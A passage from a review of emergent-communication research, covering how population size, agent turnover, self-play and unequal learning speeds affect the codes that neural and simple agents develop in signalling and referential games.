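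Compositional languages are not always easier for outsiders to learn. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote languages by hand and found that a non-compositional one can be learned as quickly as a compositional one, or faster, depending on the task. Even where a compositional language is easier to learn, this makes no difference to two agents that only talk to each other, because no outsider has to learn their code.

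### Pairs that do not understand themselves

Two agents that only ever play with each other can also communicate without sharing a language. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) gave each of two agents a different part of an image. The agents exchanged messages, and then both had to pick the right caption from ten. Trained pairs did well together, but agents paired with copies of themselves scored 10%, which is chance. In populations of three or more, where every agent played with every other, agents understood themselves as well as they understood others.

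For three agents to all understand one another, each must also understand the code it speaks. Suppose there are two meanings and two signals. With only agents A and B, communication succeeds if each listens in the code the other speaks. A and B can speak opposite codes, because nothing connects the two directions. Now add agent C. A and C both speak to B, so they must speak the same code for B to understand both. C also speaks to A, so A must listen in C's code, which is the code A speaks. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

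This argument depends on signals being scarce. If there are many spare signals, A and C can use entirely different ones, and B can learn both sets.

In Graesser and colleagues' experiments, adding agents beyond the third did not measurably change how fast the population learned. Rita and colleagues later attributed such weak effects of population size to all agents learning at the same speed.

### Reward without a shared meaning

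*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when agents with mismatched codes meet a new partner. The agents are simpler than neural networks and play Lewis's signalling game with two states (a red or green light) and two actions (opening or closing a switch). The reward is 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one. Neither agent knows the right actions in advance, and the sender never sees what the receiver did.

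Suppose that red calls for closing a switch and green for opening it. Agent A sends *x* for red, and agent B responds by closing the switch. B sends *x* for green, and A responds by opening it. Both rounds succeed, but if A heard its own signal for red, it would open the switch instead of closing it. Kondylidis and colleagues count a sender's intent as met if the sender would have responded to the signal with the same action as the receiver. A rewarded round in which the intent is not met is a successful misunderstanding.

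They ran each condition 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, they either added an agent or let two previously separated agents interact, then continued for another 10,000 rounds. The table shows averages at the end of each phase.

| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Change | Reward afterwards | Intent met afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
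| Three agents, all interact | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, two kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | These two may interact | 0.71 | 69% |

In most two-agent runs, the sender's intent ended up being met either always or never. Pairs that shared a code went on to coordinate fully with the newcomer, but pairs with opposite codes did not, because the newcomer heard *x* for red from one member of the pair and for green from the other. When a fourth agent joined three that all interacted, the average reward dropped to 0.82 over the first 100 rounds and then recovered.

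In the third condition, no newcomer joins. A and C have each played only with B, so both speak the code B understands and expect to hear the one B speaks. If these codes are opposite, A and C misunderstand each other when they first meet. One failing pair out of three gives an average reward of 1/3. If this happened in half the runs and never improved, the average across runs would be 0.67. The measured average was 0.69 after 100 rounds and still only 0.71 after 10,000, so the agents corrected almost none of these mismatches. A version with four agents in two groups ended at 0.68. Pairs and restricted groups can arrive at a shared code by chance, but only populations of at least three agents that all interacted did so reliably. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest that a larger population could contain a core of three such agents, because anyone who coordinates with one of them must share their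 code.

The learning rule helps explain why the veterans did not adapt. Each agent bases its choices on the total reward that each signal has ever earned with each meaning. In the two-agent condition, an agent sends each signal about 2,500 times in the first phase, mostly with success, but only about 800 times to the newcomer in the second. Even if all of those later rounds failed, the old meaning would still have a large positive total. Veterans this hard to change protect a shared code when a newcomer arrives, but they also preserve a mismatched one, so slow learning in old agents can stabilise a language only if they already share one.

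### Listeners that adapt to every speaker

Neural agents usually have plenty of spare messages, so a larger population need not agree on one code. Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, worked out why. In the standard design, some agents only speak and others only listen, and each listener trains with every speaker it is connected to. If it is connected to all of them, the best it can do on hearing message m is to give object x the probability

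P(x | m) = p(x) × π̄(m | x) / Σ p(y) × π̄(m | y)

Here p(x) is how often x occurs, π̄(m | x) is the probability that a speaker uses m for x, averaged over all speakers, and the sum runs over all objects y. This is Bayes' rule for a listener that does not know who is speaking.

One speaker might call the circle *a* and the square *b*, while another calls them *c* and *d*. The listeners learn all four words and every round succeeds, so neither speaker gains by changing. They would lose rounds only if they used the same word for different objects, which is easy to avoid with so many spare messages. Michel and colleagues also showed that, once the listeners interpret messages as well as possible, the training objective has the same form for any number of speakers. A bigger population therefore adds no pressure towards a common language.

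Their remedy is called partitioning. They joined each speaker to one listener to make a single agent, and trained that listener only on its own speaker's messages. Speakers still received rewards from other agents' listeners. In the example, the second agent's listener has learned only *c* and *d*, so the first speaker fails when it sends *a* to this listener. One of the two speakers then has to adopt the other's word.

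Michel and colleagues tested this on 20 agents arranged in a ring, each of which trained only with its two neighbours. They then paired agents that had never trained together.

| | Standard training | Partitioned training |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, familiar partners | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Photographs, new partners | 5.4% | 96.2% |
| Attribute lists, familiar partners | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Attribute lists, new partners | 7.8% | 40.4% |

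With standard training on photographs, accuracy between strangers rose for the first ten passes through the data and then fell, as agents specialised in communicating with their neighbours. Partitioning prevented the fall but did not give the whole ring one uniform language. Agents understood each other 96% of the time but still phrased things quite differently, with a language similarity of only 0.37 between strangers. On attribute lists, most messages between strangers still failed.

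Larger human communities develop more systematic languages, and partitioning also restored this effect in agents. In populations where everyone interacted, topographic similarity under standard training was about 0.30 whether there were 3 agents or 20. With partitioning, populations of 20 scored about 0.10 higher than populations of 5. Letting listeners train on other speakers' messages even a tenth of the time lowered the score.

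A partitioned listener does not adapt to other speakers, so they have to adapt to it. Similarly, a newcomer has to do most of the adapting with an old agent that learns slowly. But a partitioned listener still adapts to every change in its own speaker, whereas an old agent would change little as either speaker or listener.

### Agents that both speak and listen

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, argued that simulations did not model people's limited memory or the way they take turns as speaker and listener. Michel and colleagues presented partitioning as a way to tie the two roles together. Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024), in *NeLLCom-X*, consider partitioning unrealistic, because people refine their understanding in every conversation, whoever is speaking.

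In NeLLCom-X, an agent's listening network therefore learns from all its partners. Two other mechanisms link it to the agent's speaking network: the two networks share representations of words and meanings, and the agent practises by sending messages to itself after every ten turns with others. Lian and colleagues found that agents needed this self-play to keep understanding their own messages as their language changed.

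These agents first learn a small artificial language rather than inventing one from nothing. It describes 720 scenes in which someone does something to someone else, and an optional marker shows who is acted on. If word order is fixed, the marker is redundant because the order already shows this. When agents practised on their own, they dropped the marker whether or not the order was fixed, but faster when it was. Agents that had learned different languages quickly came to understand each other, and larger groups developed less redundant languages. This trade-off between word order and marking resembles the one in human languages, but the experimenters supplied both options at the start.

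In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) used agents that start without any language and must act as well as communicate. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid that contains two items. Each agent can see the value of only one item, and they must pick up the more valuable one together. At every step, each agent sends one of four symbols to the other.

| Training | Success with others | Success with a copy of itself | Language similarity |
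|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents with self-play | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

The first row repeats the finding of 2019 in a very different game, and the other two show that either self-play or a third agent is enough to remove the problem. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues call this ability to understand one's own messages interchangeability, and claim that their agents' languages share it and four other properties with human language. The evidence for the other four is weaker:

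- **Arbitrariness** means that symbols have no natural connection to their meanings. The evidence is that pairs succeeded although each agent used its own code. But the symbols were meaningless numbers to begin with, so the agents could hardly have produced anything else.
- **Displacement** is the ability to refer to things that are not present. In a second game, items appeared at different times, and the agents could exchange messages only when they stood next to each other. A simple statistical classifier could then read from the messages, better than chance, when and where an item had appeared. This shows that the messages carried the information, but not that the agents had anything like a word for "earlier".
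- **Cultural transmission** rests on a ring of 15 agents trained partly by self-play, in which similarity and success declined gradually with distance. A code can evidently spread between agents that never meet. No newcomers learned it from veterans, however, so the experiment did not test transmission across generations.
- **Compositionality** rests on topographic similarity, which rose with population size and then levelled off. But the highest score of all came from a population of two with self-play. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that such a code may suit only that one pair.

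The number of agents is no longer much of an obstacle. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports 96% average success in a population of 1,000 agents that both speak and listen.

### How human-like the best codes are

Design changes have clearly solved one early problem, since agents trained with several partners or with self-play now understand their own messages. Emergent languages have become more compositional, though not fully so, and agents still use short messages for common meanings only when longer messages are explicitly penalized. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) asked how human-like a language can become in an ordinary game with one speaker and one listener if the game's settings are chosen well.

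XferBench tests whether an invented language is useful preparation for learning a human one. The test trains a small language model on 15 million symbols of the agents' messages, then on a limited amount of text in a human language, and measures how well the model predicts more text in that language. The final score is an average over ten human languages, and lower is better. In more than 1,100 trials, an automatic search varied ten settings of the game, including the learning rate, vocabulary size and message length.

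The three best languages scored better than all earlier invented languages in the comparison. They also beat Hindi but remained well behind Mandarin, French and Arabic. The win over Hindi means little because the test splits text into units, and Hindi needs more than twice as many as French, so the model received much less Hindi text within the same limit.

Vocabulary size made a notable difference. The best codes used around 1,000 symbols out of up to about 10,000 available, whereas most earlier experiments had used fewer than 100. Earlier codes may therefore have been unlike human languages partly because their vocabularies were so small.

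Even the best codes lacked the long tail of rare words found in human languages. Their common symbols appeared about equally often, and the rest almost never appeared. Boldt and Mortensen partly expected this, because all objects in their game were equally common. The game also allowed short messages, but the agents always used the maximum length, as in 2019.

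## Newcomers as a pressure towards languages that are easy to learn

Two agents that talk only to each other gain nothing from a code that outsiders could learn. In 2019, several research groups therefore began to replace agents so that newcomers repeatedly had to learn the code, which they hoped would make it more regular.

### Iterated learning

The idea comes from iterated learning, a way to study how a language changes as it passes down a chain of learners. A pupil learns from a tutor's examples and then becomes the tutor of a new pupil. Each pupil sees only some of the tutor's messages, a restriction known as the transmission bottleneck, and must work out the rest.

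Kirby and colleagues ran such chains with people in 2008. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes the design. The first participant learned 27 random strings for 27 scenes, which combined three shapes, three colours and three movements. The strings this participant then typed from memory became the next participant's lesson. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* explains why compositional languages survive the bottleneck and random ones do not. Learners cannot work out unseen strings in a random language, but a compositional language needs only nine parts, one for each shape, colour and movement, so learners can describe scenes that were not in the lesson.

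The easiest language to learn has one word for everything. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites experiments in which chains of learners ended with degenerate languages like this when they did not have to communicate, and with compositional languages when they did.

When an agent in a referential game is replaced, the newcomer learns the code only because doing so wins rounds. It has no tutor or set lesson, and the time before the next replacement, rather than a fixed set of examples, limits how much it can learn. The veterans also keep learning, so the code can move towards the newcomer.

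### One speaker and fifty listeners

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) trained one speaker with a series of listeners. The speaker described 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, in two-symbol messages. The listener tried to pick the described object from five candidates. An untrained listener replaced the previous one every 6,000 training steps, so the speaker taught 50 listeners over 300,000 steps. In the comparison runs, the speaker kept the same listener throughout.

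Li and Bowling then froze each speaker and measured how fast 30 new listeners learned its language. Both kinds of speaker had reached about 97% success with their own listeners, but new listeners learned faster from the speakers that had taught many listeners. These speakers' topographic similarity rose to 0.59 during training, while it fell to 0.51 for speakers with a single listener. The difference is modest, and both figures are far below 1, the value for a perfectly regular code.

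Li and Bowling expected a larger group of listeners to strengthen the effect, but when they replaced the listeners one at a time, it became weaker:

| Number of listeners | Success just after a replacement | Final topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.56 |

Topographic similarity again reached 0.59 when all ten listeners were replaced at once. The benefit therefore came from the sudden loss of understanding, not from the variety of listeners.

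Their explanation lies in how the speaker learns. Its policy-gradient update has an extra term, an entropy bonus that pushes it to vary its messages:

change in θ ∝ r × gradient of log π(m | x) + λ × gradient of entropy

A new listener guesses wrong four times in five, and the reward r is then zero, so the bonus dominates and the speaker tries other messages. The speaker can then replace some old conventions with ones the new listener learns faster. When one of ten listeners is replaced, the other nine still understand the old code, so the speaker has little reason to change it. The speaker's entropy jumped at each replacement when there were one or two listeners, but not when there were ten. With a smaller bonus (λ at 0.05 instead of 0.1), new listeners had no clear effect.

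If this explanation is right, the language improved because the speaker abandoned parts of it. Li and Bowling do not report whether earlier listeners could still understand the speaker at the end. The group of ten is the encouraging case for stability, because the listeners who remained kept the speaker using the existing code.

### Which members to replace

Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, replaced agents on both sides of a conversation. An answerer saw an object, such as a solid purple square, and a questioner had to find out two of the object's three attributes. They exchanged single symbols for two rounds before the questioner answered. Each population had five questioners and five answerers. At regular intervals, the program replaced one questioner and one answerer. Depending on the rule in use, it picked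 them at random, picked the oldest, or usually picked those with the lowest accuracy.

The researchers tested whether agents could handle new combinations by keeping every object with certain pairs of values, such as green and dotted, out of training. A questioner that guessed both attributes would be right one time in 16. In the best configuration, replacement raised accuracy from 13% to 46%. All three replacement rules did better than no replacement, and none consistently beat the others.

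Cogswell and colleagues trained for what they call eight generations, but their schedule allows seven replacements, each changing only a fifth of the population. Even when the oldest agents always left, the population turned over less than one and a half times.

They also checked that newcomers had learned from veterans rather than inventing their own code. Answerers in the same population chose more similar words than answerers trained separately, and replacing agents increased the similarity. In one population, a recent arrival and an older answerer caused the same mistakes, with green circles, purple circles and red triangles. This is good evidence that the code passed to newcomers. But the comparison covers only agents that were present at the same time, so it does not show how much of the founders' code remained.

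The choice of which agents to replace mattered more in a longer experiment. In *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020) used 16 speakers and 16 listeners and replaced a quarter of each every 5,000 steps. They ran this for 500,000 steps, enough for about 25 complete turnovers if the oldest always leave. To test how easy the language was to learn, they then froze a speaker and trained a new listener with it. The new listener learned faster than with a speaker from an ordinary pair if the population had been losing its worst performers, but not if it had been losing its oldest agents or random ones. Dagan and colleagues scored each agent on its average performance up to the age of the youngest member, so replacing the worst performers removed slow learners.

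One of the two experiments measured success on new combinations and the other measured the speed of learning, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that turnover alone can make a code more general, but that making it easier to learn may also require selection among the agents.

### When old agents can no longer change

Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, had a different reason to bring in newcomers. Their agents are not neural networks. Each one keeps a weight for every word, starting at 1, and both partners add 1 to a word's weight when they use it successfully. In most of the simulations, a speaker chooses word i with probability

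wᵢ² / (sum of the squared weights of all words)

Suppose an agent has two words for an object and has used one successfully 1,000 times and the other never. The weights are 1,001 and 1, so the agent picks the second word about once in a million choices. For a newcomer, a single success makes one word four times as likely as the other. Plasticity therefore falls with age, although the model has no explicit rule that slows learning. Lipowska and Lipowski note that changing an old agent's language becomes almost impossible.

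They placed 10,000 such agents on a square grid, where each agent talked only to its neighbours. Patches of agents formed, each sharing one word, and then the borders between patches almost stopped moving. Slow learning protected each patch's word but also preserved the disagreement between patches, much as the veterans studied by Kondylidis and colleagues preserved their misunderstandings.

Lipowska and Lipowski then added renewal. Each time an agent was due to speak, there was a one in 10,000 chance that a newcomer would replace it. The borders began to move again and the patches grew. A newcomer tends to adopt the word that most of its neighbours use. Where one patch bulges into another, agents at the tip have more neighbours outside their patch than inside it, so newcomers there usually adopt the outside word. As a result, bulges flatten and small patches disappear. Lipowska and Lipowski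 compare this to surface tension, which pulls a drop of water into a round shape.

Renewal also helped when everyone could talk to everyone. With ten objects and 30 words, a population without newcomers kept using some words for more than one object. The same low rate of renewal gave each object a clear word and considerably raised the success rate.

In the grid, however, when a patch disappears, its word disappears too. Its founders would use a different word from the agents who now live there, so renewal brings agreement across the population but breaks continuity in some places. Lipowska and Lipowski left a version with age groups for later work. They suggested that if the young mostly talked to each other, the population might split into separate language communities.

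### Conventions among agents that speak and listen

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, by Toquebiau and colleagues, uses agents that both speak and listen, whereas agents in most of these models do only one. No gradients pass between agents, and each learns only from what it sees, the word it hears or sends, and the outcome of the round.

The speaker sends one word, w, for a target in a scene. Its loss is

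speaker's loss = −R × log π(w | scene, target)

where R is 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise. A success makes the word more likely, and a failure changes nothing. The listener learns from every round, because the program reveals the target after a failure:

listener's loss = −log p(target | w, scene) − β × log π(w | scene, target)

The first term trains the listener to understand the word. The second, an imitation objective, trains the listener to use the same word when it next describes that target. The weight β is normally 0.2.

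The table shows results for ten agents that had to pick out one portrait from a set of ten. Conventionality is the probability that two agents choose the same word for the same target in the same scene.

| Agents | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way, with imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Two-way, without imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Separate speakers and listeners | 88.5% | 13.8% |

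Imitation slightly reduces success but greatly increases agreement. Having agents both speak and listen makes a larger difference. When an agent that has listened later has to speak, the words it has seen work are a good choice.

Toquebiau and colleagues then tested whether more conventional languages are easier to learn. They trained populations of 100 agents on a colour game with different values of β, stopping when success reached 95%. They then added a newcomer as a listener and counted the rounds it needed to reach 95% too. Newcomers needed about 10,000 rounds on average in populations without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 where β was 1. Part of the reason is that conventional languages have fewer words. In ten-agent populations playing the same game, about nine words made up 95% of messages when agents imitated each other, and about 20 when they did not.

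They conclude that conventions and transmission favour each other, but this test shows only that conventions help a newcomer, not that a steady flow of newcomers strengthens conventions. The learning rule leaves room to doubt the second claim. When a newcomer speaks and fails, it learns nothing from the failure, while a veteran that hears it shifts towards the newcomer's word. The newcomer still learns the veterans' words when it listens, but the rule doesn't give those words priority because of their age.

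### Language change without adaptation

A population's language can also change even if none of its members do. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents built on large language models. These agents write ordinary prose based on standing instructions and the current discussion, and do not appear to remember their earlier posts. The archive covers 100 days in early 2026 and about 179,000 agents.

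The researchers selected 42 topical forums with 377,018 posts. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured week by week how similar the posts in each forum were. Similarity rose significantly in 12 forums and fell significantly in eight. On average, similarity within forums rose slightly, while posts across all the forums became less alike. Vocabularies also diverged between most pairs of forums.

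Li and colleagues tested whether members were adapting to each other by repeating the analysis on only the agents active in at least ten of the 18 calendar weeks. If adaptation explained the trend, these agents should have grown more alike, since they had the most time to adapt. In most of the 31 forums with enough such agents, their similarity stayed flat or fell. None of the forums that converged overall showed a significant rise in similarity within this group.

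The researchers attribute the trend to who joins and who leaves. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum they chose and 0.34 to another forum picked at random. Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's average stayed longer (3.7 weeks compared with 3.4) and posted more often.

The stable-cohort result is the stronger part of this argument. A first post about a cryptocurrency will resemble other posts in a cryptocurrency forum because of its subject, whatever its style. Li and colleagues showed that agents' public profiles explain little of the match, but an agent can still choose a forum that suits the post. The difference in how long agents stayed is only about two days. It is also not very surprising that agents without memory failed to adapt.

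Still, the study shows why an average over the current members is a poor guide to what any of them has learned. Forums with higher turnover also converged less, so more newcomers did not mean more agreement. In the neural populations above, newcomers start with random parameters and cannot choose which population to join, so only selective removal, such as Dagan and colleagues' rule of removing slow learners, could have a similar effect.

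### Whether an easy language is also a stable one

These studies test whether turnover makes a language more regular, more uniform or easier to learn. They do not report pairing the founders with much later members, so they do not show whether the two groups could still understand each other. Even so, a language might become so easy to learn that it stops changing.

Iterated learning offers some support for the idea that newcomers push a language towards being easy to learn. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) simulated chains of neural networks with 65,536 meanings, each with 16 yes-or-no properties. A pupil saw the tutor's messages for only 320 meanings, less than half a percent. Stability, the share of all meanings for which pupil and tutor use the same message, reached its maximum within about 20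 generations, by which time the language was fully compositional. From then on, each pupil could reconstruct the whole language from a small sample.

The first tutor's messages were random, so no pupil could have worked out the missing ones. The chain replaced this original language with a regular one, and the new language was the stable one. Stability stayed near zero when De Ponte and colleagues made some of the 16 properties much rarer than others in the lessons.

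The result also may not carry over to agents that learn from reward. A pupil in a chain trains on the tutor's messages, so any departure from them counts as an error. In a referential game, a departure lowers the reward only if the partner fails to understand it, and a partner that is still learning may soon learn to understand it. Agents might even exchange one regular code for another easily, since they could learn the new one just as quickly. Dziewoński starts from the risk that turnover can let the shared language drift and so harm communication between generations.

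## Fixed populations whose members learn at different speeds

Veterans that learn slowly might hold a code in place, but the neural experiments with newcomers were not designed to make veterans slower. Rita and colleagues introduced the idea that unequal learners matter in neural populations in 2022, but they were trying to explain why larger groups of people invent more systematic languages while larger populations of networks do not.

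### A puzzle about group size

In *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) asked 144 Dutch speakers to invent languages in twelve groups of four and twelve groups of eight. One participant typed a made-up description of a moving shape, and a partner had to pick the right scene from eight. Partners changed every round. In one group of eight, *wowo-ik* came to describe a particular shape moving up and to the right, with *wowo* for the shape, *i* for "up" and *k* for "right".

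The researchers measured structure by correlating differences in meaning with differences in wording, much as topographic similarity does. By the end, this correlation was about 0.11 higher in the groups of eight than in the small groups. The larger groups also agreed on their words as well as the small groups did, although each pair of members had met only about half as often. Some small groups never developed a system. Raviv and colleagues think that people in larger groups encounter too many different descriptions of the same scene to memorise them, so they come to prefer regular ones. In support of this, structure increased most after rounds in which the descriptions had varied most.

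Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, looked for benefits of larger populations, using up to 100 networks. Speakers described photographs, and listeners had to pick the described photograph out of 1,024. The table shows how often listeners succeeded with photographs they had not seen in training.

| Population | Faces | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pair | 89.0% | 96.1% |
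| Best of 10 separate pairs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Populations of fifty pairs did slightly worse than populations of ten. Training ten pairs separately and keeping the best one worked about as well as training them as a population, or better. Populations improved when Chaabouni and colleagues treated speakers differently from one another. In the imitation condition, they regularly took a random sample of speakers and trained the others in the sample to copy the most successful speaker's messages.

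Rita and colleagues confirmed the puzzle in a simpler game with up to 20 speakers and 20 listeners. As populations grew, topographic similarity stayed about the same, while speakers agreed less with each other and varied their own messages more. The researchers suspected this happened because the agents were too alike, in particular because they all learned at the same speed.

### How the experiment sets an agent's speed

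In the reconstruction game that Rita and colleagues used, each object has four attributes with four possible values each. The researchers held out a fifth of the 256 objects for testing. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker and listener played a batch of 1,024 rounds, and the speaker learned by policy gradient. The researchers ran every condition six times with different random seeds.

Each agent has a fixed probability *p* of learning from a batch it has just played. Otherwise it stays exactly as it was, so on average

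change per batch = p × change from one normal update

An agent with *p* = 0.01 learns from about one batch in 100.

Rita and colleagues avoided varying the learning rate because large learning rates cause destructive updates. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024), an introduction to the field, explains that too long a step can overshoot the best point and even leave the network worse than before. When speed depends on *p*, fast agents take more steps without taking longer ones.

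The two methods also make agents slow in different ways. An agent with a low learning rate learns a little from every partner, while an agent with a low *p* ignores most encounters and learns at full strength from a few. The result therefore doesn't show directly what happens when learning rates differ, although Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, mistakenly describe the agents as having random learning rates.

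### Fast speakers and slow listeners

Rita and colleagues started with two speakers and two listeners, the smallest population in which speakers can be compared with each other. They gave both speakers one learning speed and both listeners another, choosing from seven values between 0.01 and 1, so the speakers could be up to 100 times faster or slower than the listeners. In a separate test, they gave all four agents the same speed and varied it.

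The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with speed. Consistency here is the opposite of entropy, and it is highest when a speaker always uses the same message for the same object.

| Measure | Speaker speed ÷ listener speed | Common speed of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between speakers | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Consistency of each speaker | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.63 | 0.05 |
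| Accuracy on new objects | 0.34 | −0.01 |

Language quality depends heavily on the ratio between speakers' and listeners' learning speeds, and hardly at all on the absolute speeds. Languages were best when speakers learned much faster than listeners. Rita and colleagues explain this by considering the two extremes.

If speakers learn far more slowly than listeners, the listeners learn to understand a speaker almost perfectly before it changes. The speaker then earns the full reward with any code that gives each object its own message, even a very irregular one, and cannot earn more by changing it. The two speakers can also keep different codes, since the listeners have time to learn both.

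If speakers learn much faster than listeners, the listeners barely change while the speakers search for the messages that work best. Suppose the listeners give the red circle a probability of 0.6 when they receive "4 7" and 0.3 when they receive "9 2". The reward is the logarithm of this probability, so the first message earns −0.51 and the second −1.20. Both speakers have the same listeners and do best with "4 7", so they end up using the same message without hearing each other. Few messages earn the highest reward, so each speaker also becomes more consistent.

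This argument explains agreement and consistency well. It is less convincing about compositionality, because it doesn't explain why listeners that start with random parameters should respond best to compositional messages. Rita and colleagues hypothesize that fast speakers find codes that are easy to teach to slow listeners, as in Li and Bowling's experiment.

Slow learning has opposite effects in the two roles. A slow listener pushes speakers towards agreement, much as a partitioned listener does, whereas a slow speaker keeps its own habits, so its listeners have to adapt. An old agent would normally be slow in both roles, so the experiment does not show whether ageing would bring a divided population together. If the old agents already share a code, though, slow learning in both roles should help to keep it.

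Other differences between speakers and listeners had similar effects, perhaps because they also change the speed of learning. Giving speakers larger networks than listeners improved most of the scores. To see why, Rita and colleagues paired new speakers with a trained listener that no longer changed. Speakers with 512 units in their hidden layer needed about 100 batches to reach 95% accuracy, while speakers with 32 units needed about 900. The number of agents also affects how often each one learns. With one speaker and ten listeners, the speaker plays in every batch and each listener plays in one out of ten, so the speaker learns ten times as often as each listener. The best speed ratio also changed with the size of the networks.

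### Larger populations with unequal speeds

In the main experiment, each speaker and listener had its own learning speed, drawn at random once at the start. The speeds came from a log-normal distribution, which means their logarithms follow a bell curve. Half of the draws fall below 0.37, and about one in six falls above 1. An agent with a speed above 1 presumably learns from every batch.

Each population had between 2 and 20 speakers and an equal number of listeners. The first two columns of the table show how each measure correlated with population size. The last column shows how much the standard deviation across the six runs shrank from the smallest to the largest population with unequal learning speeds.

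| Measure | Equal speeds | Unequal speeds | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between speakers | −0.44 | 0.55 | 10-fold |
| Consistency of each speaker | −0.52 | 0.24 | 15-fold |
| Topographic similarity | −0.15 | 0.21 | 2-fold |
| Accuracy on new objects | −0.14 | −0.04 | little change |

When members learned at different speeds, larger populations did better on three of the four measures. Topographic similarity rose by 22% on average from the smallest to the largest populations. Unequal speeds therefore partly reproduced the human pattern, although the correlations for consistency and topographic similarity are weak.

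The main trends also appeared in a game with two attributes of ten values each. When Rita and colleagues halved the spread of the log-normal distribution, the trends weakened and the gain in topographic similarity almost disappeared. With a wider spread, the advantage of ten speakers over two grew, reaching nearly 200% for agreement between speakers.

Part of the improvement with size may arise because the smallest populations with unequal speeds do so poorly. Rita and colleagues describe agreement as low in these populations but high in populations with equal speeds. A population of two speakers and two listeners may happen to get slow speakers and fast listeners, the worst combination, and has no other members to make up for it. Some of the gain from adding members would then only offset a problem that unequal speeds had created. This can't be the whole explanation, because large populations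 with unequal speeds did better than large populations with equal speeds.

Rita and colleagues suggest that a few extreme agents shape the whole population's language. A very slow listener would constrain every speaker, because they all have to use messages it can understand. Larger populations are more likely to contain such a listener. With the paper's distribution of learning speeds, the chance of at least one listener slower than 0.05 is about 5% with two listeners and 37% with twenty. But the chance of a very slow speaker rises at the same rate, and such speakers made the language worse in the small populations. The explanation therefore requires slow listeners to have more influence than slow speakers. Varying only the listeners' speeds in a large population could test this, but Rita and colleagues did not do so.

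Even the largest populations scored below the best population of two speakers and two listeners. If the only goal were a well-structured code, training two fast speakers with two slow listeners would work better than training forty agents with random speeds.

### Stable from run to run, not over time

Rita and colleagues conclude that larger unequal populations develop more "stable" languages, meaning that scores differ less between runs, as the last column of the table shows. A language can be stable in this sense and still change over time. A population could swap all its words halfway through training and still count as stable if its final scores matched those of other runs.

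Some of this greater similarity between runs follows from the design. Every run draws new learning speeds, and random differences average out in a large population. With two speakers and two listeners, a difference of one standard deviation in average log speed makes speakers as a group 2.7 times faster or slower than listeners. With twenty of each, the factor is 1.4. Rita and colleagues attribute the result to this law of large numbers. Larger size did not make runs more alike in populations with equal speeds, which have no variation in speed to average out.

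Raviv and colleagues measure stability, in the sense relevant to drift, as how similar people's descriptions of the same scene are from one round to the next. The larger groups' languages were less stable over the whole experiment, though the difference had disappeared by the end. A larger group can therefore develop a more predictable kind of language while changing its words more along the way.

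In Rita and colleagues' populations, no agents join or leave, and an agent's speed does not depend on its age. Slow agents are slow from the first batch, when they have no code worth preserving. The experiment shows that differences in speed affect which code a population arrives at, but it does not test whether slow agents would protect an established code from newcomers. Rita and colleagues also say it is unclear how a network's training speed relates to human behaviour.

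### Population size without unequal speeds

More recent work suggests that unequal learning speeds are only one way to make large neural populations behave more like human groups. Galke and Raviv judge that Rita and colleagues only partially recovered the effect of group size. They suggest another possible reason for the mismatch with human groups, which is that most simulated agents either only speak or only listen. Lian and colleagues trained groups of agents that did both, without deliberately varying their learning speeds. The trade-off between word order and marking was stronger in larger groups, with a correlation of 0.32 in pairs and 0.73 in groups of 20.

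*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* also used agents that both speak and listen, but did not vary their learning speeds. The probability that two agents chose the same word was 91.2% in populations of 10, 91.6% in populations of 100 and 92.0% in populations of 1,000. Agreement can evidently persist through a hundredfold increase in population size without slow listeners. This does not directly test Rita and colleagues' result, because each message was a single word and could not show compositional structure.

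*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) varies how agents see instead of how fast they learn. It cites Rita and colleagues as an example of work that changes training but keeps perception identical.

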